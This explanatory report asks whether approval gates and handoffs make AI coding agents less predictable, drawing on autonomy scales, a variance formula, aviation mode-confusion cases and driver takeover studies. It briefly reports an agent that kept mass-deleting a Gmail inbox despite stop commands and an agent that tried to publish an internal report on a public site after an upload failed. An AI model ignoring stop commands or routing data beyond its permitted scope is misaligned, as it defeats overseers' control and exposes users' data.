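# Can restricting an AI agent's autonomy make its behavior less predictable?

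## The claim and its terms

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as editing files on a computer or buying goods from a website. People who use agents often restrict them by making them stop for approval or hand part of the task back to a person. Research on automation, much of it older than today's agents, gives reasons to doubt that such restrictions necessarily make an agent easier to predict, even when a person sees each step before it happens.

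Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, offers both arrangements as settings, which are listed in the company's *Choose a permission mode*. In the Manual setting, the agent reads files freely but asks for consent before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. Suppose a programmer asks it to repair a failing test. She approves its proposed edit, then its request to run the tests. It next asks to install a missing package, but she is in a meeting, so the session waits until she returns. In the auto setting, the same agent with the same model and tools makes the edit, installs the package, runs the tests and returns the finished repair. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in her place and blocks those that look destructive. Auto became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default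 in Claude Code* (2026).

The claim is that Manual, the stop-and-ask setting, can be the less predictable of the two. It gives the programmer more chances to catch a mistake, but it also makes the result depend on her attention, her schedule and whether she remembers which setting is on.

### Autonomy and the role of the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A capable model has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run alone on a simple, well-bounded job. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In its example, an agent that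 runs continuously in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator, has a great deal of autonomy and little agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps requesting feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Their scale has five levels, each named for the user's role. To show that the levels differ by design alone, they keep everything else the same: the model, which can operate a graphical interface; the tools, which are for browsing, running code and writing documents; the computer, which the agent and user share; and the request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

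| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries, summarizes reports and completes code while the user plans and leads the research | Directs the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits, then reads reports while the user analyzes data | Takes over any of the agent's work at any time |
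| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, and consults the user on which literature to explore | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent, perhaps with no means of taking over |
| 4 | Approver | Does the research, and contacts the user for login details or to confirm the report's format | Approves or rejects particular actions |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report, with analysis and figures | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

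Feng and colleagues place the most frequent back-and-forth between person and agent at level 2, where either can plan and carry out tasks, so contact does not fall steadily down this table. At level 1 the user always keeps the lead, and at level 5 the agent has no way to hand anything back. An argument about the drawbacks of passing control back and forth therefore applies most to the middle of the scale, and it is not an argument against doing the job by hand.

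Claude Code's Manual setting is hard to place on the scale because the agent does the planning, as at level 4, but needs consent almost as often as at level 1. "Autonomy" here therefore means how much work a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. Review by a second model doesn't change autonomy in this sense, because no person is involved.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 695 reported incidents by the agent's level of autonomy. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds and found every kind at both low and high autonomy, though the form of the failure changed as autonomy rose. The incidents come from public repositories, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail at either level. But the findings suggest that closer human involvement doesn't, by itself, rule out any of the 12 kinds of failure.

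### Four kinds of restriction

A scope limit restricts what an agent can reach or do, and the system enforces it without asking anyone. An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for consent before acting. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, calls the two "different controls that work together". The sandbox, a constrained environment for running commands, determines which files Codex can change and whether its commands can use the network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop for approval. A user can confine Codex to one workspace and turn approval prompts off, which leaves only a scope limit. More often, Codex works freely inside the workspace and requests permission to go beyond it, which combines a scope limit with an approval gate.

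A handoff passes control of a task from machine to person, from person to machine, or from one operator to another. After an approval, the agent continues with the next step, whereas after a handoff to a person, the person does the work. A user at level 2 who sees the agent stuck in a loop while searching for papers can take over the search and finish it, but must first find out what the agent has already done. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question how an agent should respond to such a takeover.

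The power to interrupt is a person's ability to stop the agent whenever they choose. It is the only control left at level 5, where *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an off-switch that shuts down all of the agent's activity. Until someone uses it, an off-switch requires no answers from anyone and does not affect the agent's work. An off-switch must also work when someone uses it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and did not halt despite repeated stop commands.

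### What it means to predict an agent

Predictability is how well an observer with specified information can forecast what a system will do. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) frame it as the question "what will an AI system do?" and apply it to both correct and incorrect outcomes. The definition includes the observer because one person can be better able than another to predict the same behavior. For example, a programmer at her screen knows that the agent is waiting for her, while a colleague in another building doesn't know this and expects the repair by noon.

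*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally defines unpredictability. It takes a family of forecasters with limited resources, such as data or computing power, and penalizes their probability forecasts for differing from what happens. A system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in the family can achieve. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who knows that does well. For two others, the forecaster needs to know about both the bends and the fog, and for another two, neither fact reveals a clear pattern. A passenger could therefore predict success far better for some of the systems than for others.

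A system that fails every time is perfectly predictable under this definition. Predictability therefore differs from reliability, the extent to which a system does or does not fail. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) makes the same distinction because failing could be predictable. Since a predictable system can still fail, predictability is not worth every sacrifice.

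Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose each agent attempts the same ten tasks many times. Agent A always solves the same five tasks and always fails the other five, while Agent B solves each task half the time. Both succeed in 50% of runs, but someone who has watched Agent A for a while knows which tasks to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a consistency score that captures this difference. The score averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B.

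Rabanser and colleagues treat safety separately, as the severity of the harm when something goes wrong. An agent that deletes the same folder on every run is consistent but unsafe. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which for them covers consistency, robustness and predictability. They use "predictability" more narrowly than this report does, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its own results.

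A forecast can concern the agent alone or the joint system of the agent and the people who direct or supervise it. An approval gate can make the agent easier to predict, since it will stop before the next command, while leaving the outcome uncertain, since that depends on the person's answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* includes this dependence in its formal model by treating an output as a function of the system, the task and the user. Taddeo and colleagues likewise recommend that governance focus on human-machine teams rather than on AI systems alone. The claim about restricted autonomy concerns the joint system, because the colleague who needs the repaired code receives whatever the agent and programmer produce together.

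### How an unknown mode adds uncertainty

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input. In Claude Code, the same proposed command runs immediately in one mode and waits for consent in another. The joint system of programmer and agent also has modes. The agent may be working while the programmer is available, waiting for her, or idle because she has taken over the task.

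Let Y be the outcome, expressed as a number, I the observer's information and M the mode. The law of total variance splits the observer's uncertainty about Y into two parts:

Var(Y|I) = E[Var(Y|M,I) | I] + Var(E[Y|M,I] | I)

Here E is the expected value and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. The first term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the observer learned the mode. The second term is the uncertainty added by not knowing the mode. It grows as the modes' expected outcomes get further apart, and it is zero when the observer knows the mode or when every mode has the same expected outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total equals the unpredictability score described above if the penalty is squared error and the forecaster is the best possible. For example, an event with a probability of 0.7 has a variance of 0.21 and a score of 0.21.

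The colleague wants to know how many minutes the repair will take. In this invented example, the expected time is 30 minutes if the programmer is at her desk answering prompts and 90 if the agent has to wait for her to leave a meeting. The standard deviation is 5 minutes in both cases, so the first term is 25. If the colleague thinks the two cases equally likely, he expects 60 minutes. Each case's expected time is 30 minutes from that figure, so the second term is 900. The total variance is 925, which gives a standard deviation of about 30 minutes. That would fall to 5 minutes if he looked at her screen and saw which case applied.

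If the agent instead works alone in a single mode, nobody steers it away from dead ends, so its time might have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a variance of 400. The supervised agent's variance is 925, so the autonomous agent is more predictable for the colleague who cannot see the screen. But if he has good reason to be 95% sure that the programmer is at her desk, the second term of the supervised agent's variance shrinks to 171, the total falls to 196, and the supervised agent becomes the more predictable one. The ranking reverses only because he knows more about whether the programmer is there.

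The formula assumes the observer's probabilities are right. A person who is certain of the wrong mode does worse, because the average squared error of a forecast equals the variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true expected value. If the programmer believes she left the session in auto mode, but it has stopped at a prompt, she may forecast 30 minutes and feel sure she is within five, when the right expectation is 90. Human factors researchers call this false belief "mode confusion".

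The choice of Y also matters, because an approval gate may make the finishing time harder to forecast but the worst loss easier to forecast. Waiting for approval adds variance to the number of minutes a task takes. If Y is damage, the variance can fall steeply when the programmer refuses to let the agent delete a database, because the refusal prevents a rare and enormous loss.

### The argument in three premises

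The case for the claim runs as follows.

1. Frequent handoffs, including the small ones at approval gates, add states and transitions to the joint system.
2. People misjudge the state, or respond late, at those transitions.
3. The uncertainty this adds exceeds the uncertainty that human correction removes.

Therefore the partly autonomous system is less predictable than a more autonomous system doing the same task.

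Premise 1 is the easiest to check. Anthropic lists six permission modes for Claude Code, and users can switch a running session between several of them with a keystroke. A prompt about a shell command can include the option to approve it and switch to auto mode, so one answer can change how the agent treats every later command. The starting mode also varies, since a terminal session normally opens in auto on a Pro plan and in Manual on an Enterprise plan. But auto mode has transitions too, so the comparison is between more transitions and fewer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Extra states also need not confuse users who can see them, and the status bar displays the mode for that purpose.

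Premise 2 concerns people, and its two halves affect different terms of the formula. Misjudging the state adds to the uncertainty about the mode. Responding late widens the spread of outcomes even when the observer knows the mode exactly, because nobody can predict when the response will come. Inattention can also work against the premise. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a person who approves everything promptly is highly predictable. The joint system then behaves much like the autonomous agent with pauses, and the gate adds little uncertainty and little correction.

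The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which comes close to stating the conclusion by itself; the other two premises explain how it could be true. In the formula, uncertainty about the mode must grow by more than uncertainty within each mode shrinks. Someone can accept that handoffs add states and that people misjudge them, and still reject the conclusion on the grounds that human correction matters more. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* contains an argument for each side. Without user intervention, simple errors can compound over many steps, but when the material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. The essay doesn't measure either effect, and there is no reason to expect the same balance in every task.

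The phrase "doing the same task" matters when testing the conclusion. If operators put approval gates on dangerous jobs but not on routine ones, a simple comparison of results will attribute the effects of the jobs' danger to the gates. A fair comparison keeps the model, tools and task fixed and varies only the human involvement, as in the five-level example.

Premise 1 does not apply to a pure scope limit, such as turning off an agent's network access, because the limit doesn't make the agent wait or hand control to anyone. It rules out every outcome that needs the network, which normally narrows the range of possible outcomes for any observer. The exception is a limit that blocks the route an agent would nearly always have taken and leaves several odd ones open. A failed operation can have the same effect. In one session inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent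 then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for the next step.

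## Mode confusion: misjudging what state an automated system is in

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from airline cockpits. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* dates the first reports of mode errors there to the late 1980s. This research can be used to test premises 1 and 2, because an airliner's autopilot has many modes and its pilots are trained and have strong reasons to keep track of which mode is active.

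Mode confusion can begin with an input that has more than one meaning. A typist who forgets that caps lock is on presses the right keys and gets the wrong letters. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes such an error as a joint breakdown that requires both a user who has lost track of the system's configuration and a system that responds to the same input differently in different configurations. Even an inattentive user can't make this error on a device with a separate control for every function.

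The mode can also change without a command from the operator. For example, an autopilot changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, an autopilot that is holding a chosen rate of climb or descent switches to another mode if the airspeed goes out of range. The aircraft may then climb or descend at a very different rate. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), pilots reported that the cockpit displays made such changes hard to follow.

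Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* separates two causes of surprise: an inadequate mental model, meaning a person's understanding of how the system works, and inadequate information about the system's current state. A clear display of the current mode can correct a false belief about it, but a person who can read the mode's name and doesn't know what the system does in that mode needs training.

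### Air Inter Flight 148

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot was flying and, as far as investigators could tell, followed its settings correctly. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) examines at length how the pilots might have set the wrong descent.

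The A320's autopilot had two modes for controlling a descent. Pilots set a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode and an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a button some distance away switched between them. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" and a descent at 3.3 degrees as "-3.3", according to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The letters naming the current mode were a third the size of the numerals.

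The captain had worked out that the approach required a 3.3-degree descent and said so in his briefing. He then steered by compass heading to follow a controller's instructions. The A320 paired steering by heading with vertical speed mode, and steering by track over the ground with flight path angle mode, so his choice of how to steer also determined whether the descent knob set a speed or an angle. Air Inter's procedure was to change to the track-and-angle pair before the turn toward the airport. The commission thought he might have put off the change because headings were easier to follow in the existing mode. The aircraft began its descent at the right place, settled at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain about a minute later.

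The flight recorders did not store which of the two pairs was selected, so investigators simulated the final minutes in each and compared the results with the recorded flight. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest angle the pilots could set, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The commission concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

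The commission was much less sure what the pilots believed, and it could not settle on one scenario with certainty. It considered it "quite probable" that they thought they were in flight path angle mode, either because they forgot to change modes or because they pressed the wrong button. An identical button for changing the altitude units was next to the descent knob. But the commission thought it equally probable that the captain knew he was in vertical speed mode and dialled 33 out of habit because it was the number from his briefing. That would be a slip in entering a value, not mode confusion in the strict sense. The commission considered an equipment fault "not very probable".

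Under every explanation, the crew also failed to notice how steeply the aircraft was descending. The vertical speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before impact and stayed amber. With 28 seconds left, the captain extended the airbrakes, evidently because he had noticed that the aircraft was going too fast, but he did not correct the descent that was causing the extra speed. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and both were new to the A320. The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. According to the FAA's account, they also communicated poorly, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The commission could not establish that the layout of the controls alone had caused the error. The accident is therefore good evidence that the design allowed a dangerous confusion, but weaker evidence that this confusion caused the crash.

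The two meanings of "33" show how much uncertainty an unknown mode can add. An aircraft with a ground speed of 150 knots covers about 15,190 feet per minute. On a 3.3-degree path it therefore descends at 15,190 × tan 3.3°, or about 880 feet per minute. Suppose an observer knows which digits the pilots dialled and believes there is a 5% chance that the autopilot is in vertical speed mode. The expected rates in the two modes are 2,420 feet per minute apart, so the second term of the variance formula is:

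Var(E[Y|M,I] | I) = 0.05 × 0.95 × 2,420² ≈ 278,000

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is about 530 feet per minute. If the observer learns the mode, the only remaining spread comes from the autopilot's inaccuracy in holding a chosen vertical speed, which the commission gives as plus or minus 50 feet per minute. A pilot who is certain of the wrong mode expects 880 feet per minute and is wrong by 2,420.

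The 5% is only an illustration. The commission estimated from reported incidents that errors of this sort go unnoticed for some time about once every 100,000 flying hours. If one descent in 100,000 went wrong in this way, the same calculation would give a standard deviation of only about 8 feet per minute. Rare mode confusion therefore has almost no effect on an ordinary forecast of the descent rate, even though it can cause a fatal descent. Mode confusion has to be fairly common to support an argument based on total variance, but not to support one based on the worst outcome.

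### How often automation surprises pilots

Surveys of pilots usually measure automation surprise, which occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Mode confusion is one of its causes. In the original survey, which Wiener published in 1989, about 55% of pilots with more than a year's experience on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the aircraft's flight management system.

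Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied said the automation still surprised them. The figure was 79% among pilots with less than 1,200 hours of line experience and roughly a third among those with more. Experience seems to help a good deal, although a single survey can't show that individual pilots improved over time. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with surprises to report may have been more likely to do so, so the percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general.

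Pilots also described particular surprises in the questionnaire. They gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode when the airspeed went out of range. In another 10 reports, pilots were confused about which target the autopilot was following, because they could enter targets both on a panel and in the flight computer. They also reported trouble entering data 54 times, for the simpler reason that the airline was using three versions of the software, which did not all accept the same format.

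The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, a mode in which the computer flies a programmed series of climbs and descents on its own. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft later flew past the point where it should have started descending. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

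Sarter and Woods also observed 10 crews in 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300, because a questionnaire captures only what pilots notice and remember. They concluded that the difficulties came partly from poor feedback about what the automation was doing. "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", a paper in the same collection, a version of which appeared in a journal in 1995, calls for a revised concept of mode error as environments become more automated. The older concept suited a machine that stayed in the mode its user had chosen, but a pilot must track mode changes that the autopilot makes on its own.

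Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, made a later count using reports that airline crews filed to a US safety database in 2012. Of the 558 reports that mentioned automation, 234 described a surprise. The surprise was an unexpected mode change in only 10 of these. In 149, or 64%, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Trippe and Mauro classified each event by what surprised the crew, so some of those cases may have begun with a misjudged mode. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat every automation surprise as mode confusion. Crews choose whether to file these reports, so the counts do not give a rate per flight.

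Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' own actions triggered it in 140 of them, and in 73 of those the pilots were trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control. In a typical case, a controller changed the route, the pilots made a mistake reprogramming the computer, and some time later the aircraft turned the wrong way. Controllers noticed before the pilots did in 63% of all cases in which the aircraft went off course.

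These figures support at least the half of premise 2 that says people misjudge the system's state, but they don't show that less autonomy makes the misjudgment more common. Vertical navigation, one of the most autonomous modes on the aircraft, was in use in 72 of the surprises that Trippe and Mauro studied. Pilots were setting each target themselves through the panel in only 28. We can't use these counts to compare risk without knowing how many hours crews spent in each mode. But many of the reports describe a person interrupting an automated plan at short notice, a form of human involvement that approval gates and handoffs also require.

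### Searching a design for mode confusion

Test flights can miss mode confusion. Before authorities certified the A320, observers recorded 81 crew errors during 50 flights and another 16 during 20 simulator sessions. According to the Commission of Investigation, none of these errors showed a misunderstanding of the flight modes that observers could attribute to the cockpit's unfamiliar features. An error that goes unnoticed once in 100,000 flying hours would be very unlikely to appear in such a small sample.

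*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) proposed examining the design itself for mode confusion. The method uses two state machines, each a list of possible states and rules for moving between them. One describes the automated system, and the other describes what a reasonable operator believes about it. A computer program applies every possible sequence of events to both and looks for a point where they disagree. This exhaustive search is a form of model checking, which engineers also use to find faults in computer hardware.

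Rushby tried the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. Setting that altitude turned on "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft level off when it gets there. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot automatically entered a smooth levelling-off mode and turned altitude capture off, since it had apparently done its job. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and back into a steady climb, which now had no upper limit. At 5,000 feet the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

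In Rushby's model, the pilot believes that altitude capture, once on, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. This simplified belief is correct in most situations, but the search found the following sequence in which it is wrong.

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Altitude capture | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
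| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot turns on altitude capture | Vertical speed | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | No | Yes |

In the third row, the autopilot has changed its mode and turned altitude capture off, but the pilot's expectation is still correct. The autopilot's behavior differs from what the pilot expects only once the pilot acts. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the system's state for some time without any sign of trouble, and then get an unexpected result from a routine input.

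The search took 0.24 seconds. Leveson and Palmer had examined the same incident by hand and proposed keeping altitude capture on until the aircraft reached its chosen altitude. When Rushby applied this repair, the program found a new disagreement. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current altitude partway through the climb, the repaired autopilot canceled altitude capture, but the pilot in the model still expected it to be on. Rushby corrected that and found one more. A pilot who pressed the capture button again near the chosen altitude would expect this to cancel the levelling-off, but the aircraft would continue it. After he made the autopilot ignore that second press, the program checked all seven possible states and found no disagreement.

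He also modeled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about altitude capture flip at any moment, which produced many disagreements between that belief and the autopilot's state. He then added a light that was on exactly when altitude capture was on, and had the pilot check it before every action. In the repaired design, the pilot's belief then matched the autopilot's state after every action the pilot took. The light was not enough by itself, because the autopilot still had to ignore the second press of the capture button.

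The method relies on an analyst's guess about what a reasonable operator believes. Rushby did not know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real one, and his model leaves out the demands on a pilot's attention. The search can prove that a design permits a disagreement, but it can't estimate the probability that real operators will run into it, which the variance formula requires. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the method with simulation to look for problems between pilots and automation early in design.

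The same comparison could apply to Claude Code, where one answer to a prompt can both approve a command and turn on auto mode. A programmer who notices only the approval expects to see the next command before it runs, and is surprised only when she doesn't.

### Whether less autonomy means more modes

A system with n modes has up to n(n − 1) direct transitions, since each mode can lead to every other. Two modes allow up to 2 transitions, and Claude Code's six permission modes allow up to 30. Adding one mode to a system with n modes creates up to 2n new transitions, so a small extension can greatly increase the number of situations that the operator has to understand. Designers can reduce the number of transitions by leaving some out or blocking them, as Rushby did with the capture button.

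The formula gives premise 1 only partial support, because n depends on the design and not directly on the amount of autonomy. An agent that must always ask for consent before acting has a single permission mode, while an airliner that can fly for hours without a command from its pilots can still have many modes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, associates mode confusion with systems that allow for multiple levels of automation. The 737-300 is one such system, with modes ranging from nearly manual flight to a fully programmed route. Modes accumulate when a system lets people move between levels of autonomy, so premise 1 is strongest for a system that often switches between working alone and working under supervision, and weak for one that stays at a single low level.

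Premise 2 is better supported, though it does not hold for every operator or display. Experienced pilots reported fewer surprises, and a pilot who reliably checks an accurate display can avoid many of them. Mistakes about modes occur with uncrewed craft as well as airliners, including drone boats and the Predator aircraft, whose autopilot display contributed to the problem. The evidence from pilots is less informative about the other half of the premise, late responses, which depends on how long people need to take over from automation.

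### The case for better displays and fewer modes

If mode confusion comes from poor design, designers can reduce it without giving the system more autonomy. In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface*, the Commission of Investigation called for the A320 to show descent targets in unambiguous units and to repeat them on the pilots' main flight display. Airbus later added two zeros to the displayed vertical speed, so that a pilot who dialled 3,300 feet per minute would see "-3300" instead of "-33". Pilots kept the same control over the aircraft. The change made the two modes easier to tell apart, which reduces the uncertainty about the mode in the variance formula.

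Removing modes can go further, because it leaves fewer to confuse. If the A320 had let pilots set a descent only by flight path angle, the digits 33 could not have meant 3,300 feet per minute. But pilots would have lost some flexibility, since they sometimes need to control the rate of descent directly. A programmer might likewise give up the ability to switch an agent's permissions during a session in order to always know what it will do with a command.

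This is a serious objection to the claim that restricted autonomy makes a system less predictable. On this view, people do lose track of modes, but the interface is the cause. If a simple display change removes most of the confusion, then we learn little about approval gates in general by comparing a badly designed one with a more autonomous agent. A fair test would use the best available display for both systems.

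Better displays help only if pilots look at them. The amber warning on Flight 148 was visible for about 40 seconds, and neither pilot responded to it. The commission doubted that training could rule out such lapses, and noted that a pilot can glance at a display and still misunderstand what the automation is doing. Trippe and Mauro likewise found no single intervention that would prevent automation surprises. They recommended combining better training, displays that predict the flight path, and fewer disruptive instructions from controllers.

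Some protections work even when the operator is wrong about the mode. A ground proximity warning system measures the aircraft's height above the terrain and sounds an alarm if the descent is dangerous. In the commission's simulation, such a system would have given Flight 148 its first useful warning about 18 seconds before impact. Pilots trained to use the system react in about 5 or 6 seconds, according to the manufacturer, and stopping the descent would have taken another 5 to 7. The crew could have avoided the mountain without first working out which mode the autopilot was in.

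## Handoffs from machine to person

A ground proximity warning requires one rehearsed response, but in most handoffs the person has to work out what is happening before choosing what to do. How long this takes, and how much that time varies, is relevant to the claim in the second half of premise 2 that people respond late at transitions.

### The steps of a handoff

Suppose a car is driving itself along a highway while its driver reads. A broken-down truck blocks the lane ahead, and the software can't handle this. The handoff has five steps, and each can fail:

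1. **The car detects the trouble.** Its sensors may miss the truck, or its software may recognize the problem only when little time remains.
2. **It alerts the driver.** A driver who is reading can easily miss a light on the dashboard.
3. **The driver rebuilds an understanding of the situation.** She may see the truck but not the motorcycle in the next lane.
4. **She decides what to do.** Under time pressure, she may change lanes when braking would be safer.
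5. **She acts.** She may have a phone in her hand, or steer too sharply.

Takeover time runs from the alert to the driver's first control action. The time budget runs from the alert to the moment the car would reach an obstacle, such as a truck. If the car detects the obstacle late, this shortens the budget without lengthening the takeover time, so even a quick driver can respond too late.

### Why a supervisor is poorly placed to take over

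The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which is usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Removing the easy parts of the operator's job can therefore make the hard parts harder.

One reason is that skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the process like a beginner. He also may not know whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy correction.

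Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

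In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of awareness and skill in a person who supervises automation and must then take over. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five arrangements: the person made every decision unaided, or the program offered advice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person objected, or made every decision itself.

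The program then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with lower situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening and what it means. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

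A person who takes part in the decisions may be better prepared for a failure than one who has watched the machine work alone for hours, which counts against a simple version of the claim that restricting autonomy makes an agent less predictable. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Greater autonomy can make handoffs rarer but harder. If engineers cut a system's handoffs from ten a month to one, failed handoffs become rarer only if the chance of failure at each one rises less than tenfold.

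### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Average takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry.

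To find out what lengthens takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 seconds |
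| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 seconds |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and audible alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The degree of automation did have an effect in a statistical model of all 520 averages. In otherwise typical conditions, the model gives 1.62 seconds for automation that requires the driver to watch the road and 2.15 seconds for automation that lets her do something else.

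A long takeover time isn't always a bad sign. Drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position, and some of the fastest responses in the experiments involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

Predictability depends more on the spread than on the mean. If every driver took exactly 2.72 seconds, engineers could plan around the delay. The 520 averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this measures variation between experimental conditions and excludes variation among drivers in the same condition. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists 28 conditions from three experiments. The standard deviation among drivers within each condition ranged from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds.

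The variance formula can combine the two kinds of spread, with driving conditions in place of the mode. The average variance within the 28 conditions is about 1.5, and the variance between Zhang's averages is about 2.1. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.2 seconds for an observer who knows the conditions and about 1.9 seconds for one who doesn't. These estimates are rough because the two variances come from different sets of studies. At 120 kilometers per hour, a car travels 33 meters in each second of delay.

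The standard deviation also understates the danger from the slowest drivers, because takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the spread. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.32 seconds in medium traffic, while the standard deviation rose from 0.97 to 1.44 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which is a common right-skewed one, the share of drivers who need more than five seconds rises from about 2% to about 12%, although the mean rises by only 0.74 seconds.

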